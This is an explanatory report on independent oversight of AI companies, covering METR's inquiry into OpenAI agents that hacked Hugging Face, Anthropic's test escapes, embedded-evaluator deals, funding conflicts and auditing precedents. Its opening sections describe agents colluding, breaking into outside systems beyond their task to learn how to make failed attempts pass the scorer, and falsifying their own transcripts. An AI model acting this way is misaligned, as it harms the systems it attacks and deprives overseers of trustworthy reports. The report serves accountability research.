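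Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, went to OpenAI's offices on 29 July with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice in August after they questioned how it had compiled the data and complained that the data were incomplete. They spent six days on site in total. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material, as they reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

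OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts showing the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and copies of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators used these to reconstruct what had happened. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and intended each to work alone. Some had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and many of them worked together on ways to cheat. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though agents recognised that it was outside their assigned work.

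OpenAI had first said publicly that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents did so mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make a failed attempt look like a success. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never installed that check.

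In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had falsified part of its own record. This affects how far such investigations can be trusted, because transcripts were the investigators' main evidence. All the cases METR saw were small, but more capable agents might alter their transcripts more thoroughly.

The investigators described several weaknesses in their work. OpenAI's data did not capture all of the agents' communication, and the investigators could not run new experiments on the internal model most involved in the incident, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the three investigators to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These analysis agents were often unreliable, and one failed to make clear that an action it described was malicious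 and deceptive. Most of this analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the incident.

The extra time allowed the investigators to correct at least one misunderstanding. They had thought a term in the messages meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, which turned out to be one of the main organisers. If OpenAI had kept to its two-day plan, the investigators might have published the mistake.

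The scope was also narrow. OpenAI set the dates, and the inquiry covered seven questions. It left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. An outsider could therefore learn a good deal about what the agents did in one week of July, but much less about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

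OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information, but it agreed beforehand that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote only thirty publicly, so they paraphrased others. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

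Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside investigators' analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so agreement between the two documents would not mean METR had endorsed OpenAI's account.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic had a similar problem when its models reached the open internet without authorisation in four cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released versions. Anthropic found the cases by scanning about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One case dated from January, but the company did not find it until August.

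Claude models also got into the real systems of outside organisations, and METR was investigating by early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR proposes to conduct such inquiries by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. That could help test the "misconfiguration" explanation that Anthropic gave Congress and later walked back. A badly sealed test environment would explain how a model got out, but not why it then entered other people's systems.

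METR seems to have published no findings from this inquiry by early December 2026. The Indian Express noted in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR's November report on Anthropic, about the speed of AI development, was a separate project. For now, the public account of the four incidents comes mainly from the company whose models caused them.

### Amodei's proposal and the White House accord

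On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that they would be able to observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and question staff. They could also check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. An investigator who arrives after an incident, by contrast, depends on records that other people collected.

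Sam Altman quickly said OpenAI would give outsiders similar access. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and their safeguards, with access "comparable to an employee's". Anthropic said the details were still being worked out. The same day, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". One of their conditions was that evaluators have no other significant business with AI companies. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies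 already ran a joint business group, so Accenture seems unlikely to meet that condition.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
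- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from both the internal and the external checkers.

Under these clauses, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an auditor's findings go to the board, but the company doesn't have to publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord sets up no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. The accord is not binding, though the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,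 Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord nevertheless lets watchdogs check whether a company has an outside auditor, since they can ask for the auditor's name. It would be much harder for them to find out whether the auditor had seen anything important.

### METR moves into Anthropic

Publication was the hardest part of the negotiations. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 14 October METR published its own proposals, asking companies to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators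 publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic told its employees that they could share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models were off limits.

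The last exception matters most for safety, because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read. Anthropic was worried that evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it said it would generally try to share design details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needed them. The team also works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers with other projects at Anthropic can't see its material. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means few of the team's colleagues can check its judgement.

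METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. These are better terms than METR had at OpenAI in August.

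Other evaluators have fewer rights than METR, which in October was the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Those in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. When an "independent evaluator" has approved something at Anthropic, readers therefore need to know which tier the evaluator was in.

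Anthropic compared the arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admitted that the parallel was imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR can only publish or complain.

OpenAI has moved more slowly, at least in public. On 9 October, while defending its dismissal of METR's main technical contact and two colleagues, it said it would announce details of its contracts with outside assessors "in the coming weeks", according to a CNBC article carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). By early December it did not appear to have named an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's arrangement with METR was therefore the only one known to have started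 with employee-like access, and the team had been in place for less than two months.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The most detailed investigation so far was a separate project that Anthropic and METR had arranged before Amodei's essay. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous abilities before its safeguards are ready. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

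METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

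METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was much less sure of this. On average, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates are easy to inflate, and they can't directly measure the company's progress, since progress had only doubled.

The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For instance, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss,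 and acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Members of the METR team also disagreed with each other about parts of the evidence.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially harmful and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they mean that a company may have most reason to withhold the evidence that would best show how dangerous its progress is. In 2025 METR saw fairly little of Anthropic's internal data, but the public could read most of what mattered. A year later METR saw far more, and a much smaller share of it was made public.

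METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that outsiders could not otherwise have noticed. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the version that METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

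That difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra wrote, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that it looked to her as though Anthropic had since crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised an analysis from Anthropic of where it stood against its scaling policy.

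### Who controls what

The table compares the terms of four investigations. No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to give METR access, and the last row assumes that no private contract prevented them from withdrawing it.

| | Sabotage report review, 2025 | Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | Acceleration assessment, autumn 2026 | Embedded METR team, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | Anthropic's own argument about sabotage | Seven questions about events between dates set by OpenAI | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
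| Which records are shown | Full report, internal critique and answers to questions | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages | Internal data on training, test scores and AI use | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, except customer data, privileged material and model design |
| What is redacted | Nothing in METR's review; small parts of Anthropic's report | Potentially any non-public information beyond the scope and terms | Potentially any non-public information; in practice, most of the key evidence | Only information in narrow categories fixed in advance |
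| Who may publish | METR, after Anthropic's review | METR and Redwood, after OpenAI's redactions | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | METR, with no veto for Anthropic |
| Who can end access | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |

METR gained more freedom to choose its subject and publish its conclusions, but in every case the company could still end its access.

### Can invited investigators be independent?

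Critics of the Hugging Face inquiry focused on this dependence. OpenAI could refuse to invite METR or Redwood after the next incident, or withdraw the free computing that made the analysis possible, so the investigators had a reason not to offend it. Some critics wanted an AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees. A company that chooses its own investigators can also pass over anyone it expects to be hostile.

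METR conceded much of this in a footnote to its Hugging Face report. Its work relies on good relationships with companies, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also noted that OpenAI had answered their questions and supplied more data on request, and argued that the inquiry set a strong precedent for bringing outsiders in early.

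METR's record gives this answer some support. In May 2026 METR said publicly that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion about catastrophic risk, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator had. In November, weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR published a finding about acceleration that was awkward for the company because its chief executive had just called for a slowdown. An evaluator afraid of losing access would probably have been more careful.

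The admission in the footnote still matters, because this kind of pressure is more likely to affect a report's emphasis and scope than its headline conclusion. METR's rule about disclosing redactions helps readers see what a company has removed from a finished report, but not any questions the investigators decided not to press or any sentences they softened to keep a good relationship.

Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Anthropic has told its staff that they may do so. One of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October said the dismissals left some staff afraid to speak to outside organisations. METR had asked for private interviews, but these would help only if staff believed the company would not punish them for what they said.

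When access is voluntary, companies that have little to hide or want a reputation for openness have the most reason to let investigators in. The White House accord commits xAI and Meta, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, to hiring an outside auditor, but each company can choose one that asks easier questions than METR does. Under the accord's terms, the company could share the auditor's report only with its board.

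## Who pays the watchdogs, and the pressure put on them

An evaluator that relies on an AI company for income has a reason to please it, even if the company never asks for a favour. METR takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic pays Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named. Critics have questioned whether either can be independent. OpenAI has used a lawsuit to ask who was paying its critics.

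### METR's donors

Most of METR's funding comes from donations. In early 2026, its listed supporters included the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED; foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, Pew and Packard; individuals from the trading firm Jane Street; and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

METR's rule used to be looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on a forum, under the username elizabethbarnes, that METR would consider gifts from individual employees, other than senior decision-makers, if such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of how METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

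In August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, CNBC reported. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it can probably offend a company without worrying about its payroll.

Barnes's other example was free access to models, which several companies gave METR even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. METR could pay to use public models, but only the developer can let it test an unreleased one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor that refuses payment may still fear that it will get no more work after an unfavourable report.

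METR received no payment for assessing whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. But according to Tom's Guide, it disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

### Accenture and the evaluators' letter

Accenture's relationship with Anthropic is far more commercial. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the firm and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Nine months later, it chose Accenture to check its safety work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent. It acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, and thought the money should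 eventually come from "pooled or government sources", The Straits Times reported.

On the day of that announcement, researchers published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions. The signatories object to payment that depends on the findings, but not to a company paying its evaluator. They also object to AI companies owning or governing an evaluator, and to an evaluator having other significant business with the company. They want funding that would survive an unflattering report, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

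The condition about other business has a precedent in accounting. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts while earning slightly more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. Congress then barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

Anthropic set out a narrower test in October, under which an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a good case for passing the financial part. Even if Anthropic spent the whole $1 billion on Accenture's fees, that would equal only about 1.4% of one year of Accenture's revenue, which is around $70 billion. But Accenture also earns money by helping clients use Claude, and a damaging report could put those clients off. The letter's condition covers this problem,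 while a test of dependence can miss it.

Some signatories worked for organisations that could benefit from a ban on other business, since it would rule out a large consultancy that might otherwise take work from them. These signatories included the chief executives of the evaluators Transluce and Vals AI and staff from METR and SecureBio, all signing in a personal capacity. The argument doesn't depend on who makes it, though, and many signatories were academics with no evaluation business to protect.

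### Shared friends, offices and beliefs

Dario Amodei's September essay named METR as an example of the evaluators he had in mind. Conservative outlets soon objected that METR belonged to the same circle as Anthropic's leaders. Much of their evidence came from the New York Post, so their articles amount to one set of findings.

METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano led. Christiano had worked with Amodei at OpenAI and shared a house with him, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026). Townhall said Christiano had also held an early position on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that METR's leaders had professional or family ties to him. Amodei's sister Daniela, another Anthropic co-founder, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company and founded two organisations that direct charitable money.

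Both outlets say these people are part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. Townhall reported the argument that shared staff, investors and assumptions could make METR less willing to challenge Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence. METR rejects this account and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

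That reply addresses payment but not personal ties, which METR has disclosed. It wrote in a report that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) praised METR's candour but compared these ties with the rules for accountants, under which having lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be a conflict of interest. A large accounting firm can send someone else, but METR has far fewer people to choose from, and many specialists in AI risk have worked or trained with one another.

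Not all of these ties favour Anthropic. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so METR's links to him are also links to Anthropic's closest rival. METR also publicly criticised Anthropic in May, which is some evidence against favouritism.

Shared beliefs could make METR either easier or harder on Anthropic. The Blaze called the fears of Anthropic employees "manufactured", so part of its complaint is that METR takes those fears seriously. But an evaluator who thinks AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to be hard on a company that might build such a system. Shared beliefs are more likely to affect which questions METR chooses to study. If METR and Anthropic both worry mainly about catastrophes, neither may look closely at the ordinary harms that critics such as Heidy Khlaaf consider more urgent.

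### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

In September the writer Kevin Bass tried to trace METR's funding back to Anthropic. His post on X drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Bass argued that Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help fund his foundation, Good Ventures, and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos did not check the claim.

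Forbes estimated that the donated shares amounted to up to 0.8% of Anthropic. A stake of that size would have been worth more than $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in his foundation and that he did not personally benefit from them. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said they had not literally gone to his organisation.

Bass's argument is weaker in its last step, from those organisations to METR. Neither organisation appears on METR's early 2026 list of supporters. The list is incomplete, though, and it includes pooled funds, which combine money from many donors.

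A more direct connection on the list is the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR has received money on its recommendation, and the fund's main donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. METR's ban doesn't apply to him because it covers people who work for AI companies, and he is an investor. The connection doesn't show that he influenced METR's findings, and he has publicly supported slowing AI development, which is unlikely to help his investment. But an outsider who knew only that METR refused money from AI companies would not expect some of its funding to come through an Anthropic shareholder.

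The Center for AI Safety, which organised the MisAnthropic Statement, has made the broader accusation that safety organisations are not alarmed enough about Anthropic. Conservative critics, by contrast, fear that the movement's members will protect one another and spread alarm about AI. The Center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* described Anthropic's leadership as "roughly" the sole funder of the AI safety field. The Center believes that organisations and researchers therefore avoid criticising the company for fear of losing future grants or jobs.

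"Sole funder" is an exaggeration of who funds the field now. METR's list alone includes a government institute and several foundations that long predate Anthropic. The Center's argument about future money is stronger. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company was worth $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. A small nonprofit could reasonably expect some of its future donors to be rich because of Anthropic, and might soften its criticism without being asked.

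METR's rule would bar donations from Anthropic's co-founders while they work there. It is less clear whether METR would accept money from a foundation that they had endowed but did not direct, or from an employee who had left with a fortune in shares.

Many people have criticised Anthropic despite these incentives. More than 1,000 signed the MisAnthropic Statement within a week, and METR published its awkward findings on acceleration in the same month. This shows that the pressure isn't overwhelming, but any critics who kept quiet would not be counted. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has a relevant connection of his own, since he has advised xAI, an Anthropic competitor, for a token salary.

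### OpenAI's subpoenas

The Midas Project has faced the opposite suspicion, that OpenAI's rivals were behind it. OpenAI was already making this kind of argument about its critics before *The OpenAI Files* came out. In May 2025, its lawyers wrote to California's attorney general about a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits and community groups that opposed the restructuring. Obsolete reported that they mentioned Elon Musk nearly twenty times and wrote that legal arguments against the plan "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". At about the same time, OpenAI was emailing members of the coalition to offer a partnership built on trust. Not For Private Gain, a separate group of critics, said that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from Musk or any other competitor.

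Musk's lawsuit gave OpenAI a way to look for evidence. In American civil cases, lawyers for either side can generally subpoena someone outside the case without first asking a judge. The recipient can object that the demand is too broad, but may need to hire a lawyer to do it. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, OpenAI subpoenaed Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that the company had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it.

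Johnston said that OpenAI wanted every text message and document connected in any way with its restructuring. OpenAI also asked which former employees, congressional offices and potential investors the Midas Project had spoken to, and what the group had told them. A watchdog that handed over such records could expose the people who had helped it. At OpenAI, some of those people had only recently been released from promises never to criticise the company.

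Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued, which raised "transparency questions". Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if asked. He said the group had been even harsher about Musk's xAI and had called OpenAI "saintly" by comparison.

Kwon was roughly right about the dates. Nineteen months before October 2025 was March 2024, and Musk had filed his first suit at the end of February. But the Midas Project first campaigned against Cognition, which would be an odd first target for a group Musk had set up to attack OpenAI. There is no public evidence that he funded it.

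OpenAI had a legitimate question about who funded the group. If a competitor had secretly paid for *The OpenAI Files*, readers would have wanted to know, and American charities do not usually have to name their donors in public. Johnston's denial also does not rule out money from a foundation that owns shares in a competitor. But a list of donors would have answered most of this, and OpenAI did not need the group's conversations with former employees and congressional staff to get that information.

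OpenAI had a more obvious reason to question Encode, which also received a subpoena, because Encode had filed a brief in the case opposing the restructuring. No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI's demands to the nonprofits were too broad. A ruling in OpenAI's favour would not settle whether the company also meant to intimidate its critics, since a company can have a lawful reason for a subpoena and still welcome the effect on its critics.

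Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project because of news coverage of its part in the lawsuit. He suggested that making an organisation uninsurable could limit its speech as effectively as intimidation does. The brokers have not publicly given their account, and they may simply have wanted to avoid a client in expensive litigation. That would still be a serious problem for small watchdogs, because a company could raise their costs with a subpoena even if it never won anything in court.

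When the subpoenas became public, OpenAI and other technology companies were also fighting a California bill to restrict minors' use of chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Silicon Valley executives and investors had also put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a new super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future must name its donors to the federal election regulator, so the public can learn more about who funds it than about who funds many of the industry's critics.

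### What changed when someone else paid the auditors

Most arguments about evaluators' independence rest on incentives and anecdotes. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested auditors' independence directly in a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. The state required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI company chooses and pays an evaluator.

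The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once over two years:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements.
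- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, while the repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report wrongly that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their honesty or skill.

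The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most likely to face action from the regulator once it received accurate figures.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Someone who copied only the central pool might get a much smaller effect. The comparison with AI evaluation is therefore most useful if it covers all the main features:

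| | Gujarat's usual system | Gujarat's experiment | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | Anthropic, if METR agrees | Anthropic, if Accenture agrees |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| What the auditor risks with a harsh report | Losing the client | Little, if the readings are accurate | Losing access | Losing the contract and other business |
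| Who repeats the work | Hardly anybody | Independent engineers, on a random sample | Nobody with the same access | Nobody with the same access |
| Who can punish the audited company | The state regulator | The state regulator | California, if the company breaks SB 53 | California, if the company breaks SB 53 |

Accenture's position resembles that of auditors under the old system in Gujarat, though its reputation is worth far more than a local auditor's, which gives it a better reason to be honest. METR has solved the problem of payment but not of selection. Neither has anything like the repeat measurements, which may be the hardest feature to copy. An engineer can put a second probe in a chimney and compare two numbers, but a judgement that a model poses a "very low" risk of catastrophe can't be checked that way, and two careful, honest evaluators could disagree about it. A partial substitute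 is the open letter's request that companies embed several evaluators and let them say publicly where their conclusions differ.

Random assignment would also be difficult for frontier AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a market of auditors who could all take the same measurements. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and an evaluator good at biosecurity may know little about testing models for deception. Companies would probably object to an evaluator they don't know seeing their secrets. An outside body could still choose from a short list of qualified evaluators, which would at least prevent a company from picking the most lenient one.

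A central pool looks easier to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It argues that philanthropy, which has funded this work so far, is too small and unpredictable to rely on. Anthropic has stated a similar preference, for pooled or government money. But if contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked an evaluator's report could stop paying, so evaluators would have a reason to please every company instead of just one.

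## What companies and governments did after watchdogs' findings

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, after months of criticism from outside groups. Two attorneys general, several investors and Elon Musk were also putting pressure on the company, so the timing alone doesn't show that the critics caused the reversal. A watchdog deserves credit only if the company or government would probably have acted differently, or later, without it. OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit agreements in May 2024 is easier to judge than most cases, because it came within days of Vox's reports and no regulator had publicly intervened.

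### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

In January 2025 a coalition of dozens of Californian nonprofits, now called EyesOnOpenAI, asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate OpenAI's planned conversion to a for-profit model. In April it petitioned him to stop the conversion, with support from labour groups including California's Teamsters union. The petitioners said OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets and wanted to give a handful of investors and senior employees control over AI and its profits, according to Bug's Croatian report *Ne prelasku OpenAi-ja na profitni model*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening the nonprofit.

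The same month, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, and Not For Private Gain published an open letter to the attorneys general. EyesOnOpenAI had emphasized the price and wanted an independent valuation of what the nonprofit was giving up. The former employees and Not For Private Gain thought no price could be high enough. One former employee asked how much a charity for safe nuclear technology should have accepted in 1943 for control of the Manhattan Project.

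When OpenAI backed down on 5 May, it addressed the objection about control more than the one about price. The company said it had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) also mentions discussions with both offices and with nonprofits.

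The coalition probably did not prompt Bonta to open his investigation, although it describes itself in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) as "one of the driving forces" that pushed him to investigate. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) described the investigation on 23 January as already under way. Bonta's office later said that it had lasted a year and a half by October 2025, so it would have begun in spring 2024, well before the coalition wrote to him.

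The attorneys general could also have forced a retreat on their own. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so both states' attorneys general had power over its charitable assets. OpenAI faced a deadline that they did not. The $6.6 billion it raised in late 2024 would turn into debt if it failed to restructure (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*), and SoftBank could reclaim part of a later investment. Musk's lawsuit threatened further delay. OpenAI therefore had good reason to give the two offices what they wanted.

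The critics may have influenced the attorneys general. Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain believes that public advocacy gave them "wind at their back" against a rich opponent. He took part in the campaign, so he isn't a neutral judge, but both attorneys general are elected, and politicians can more easily obstruct a large local employer when dozens of civic groups are asking them to. Their lawyers could have worked out the argument about control without the critics, since it is a basic question in charity law. The campaign probably made the company's retreat larger or quicker, but was unlikely to have produced one without the attorneys general.

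### The terms of October 2025

In September, before the deal was final, Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI about a Californian teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote. They added that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to release AI safely and that they would enforce this. These deaths may therefore have influenced the safety terms they obtained the following month as much as anything a watchdog published.

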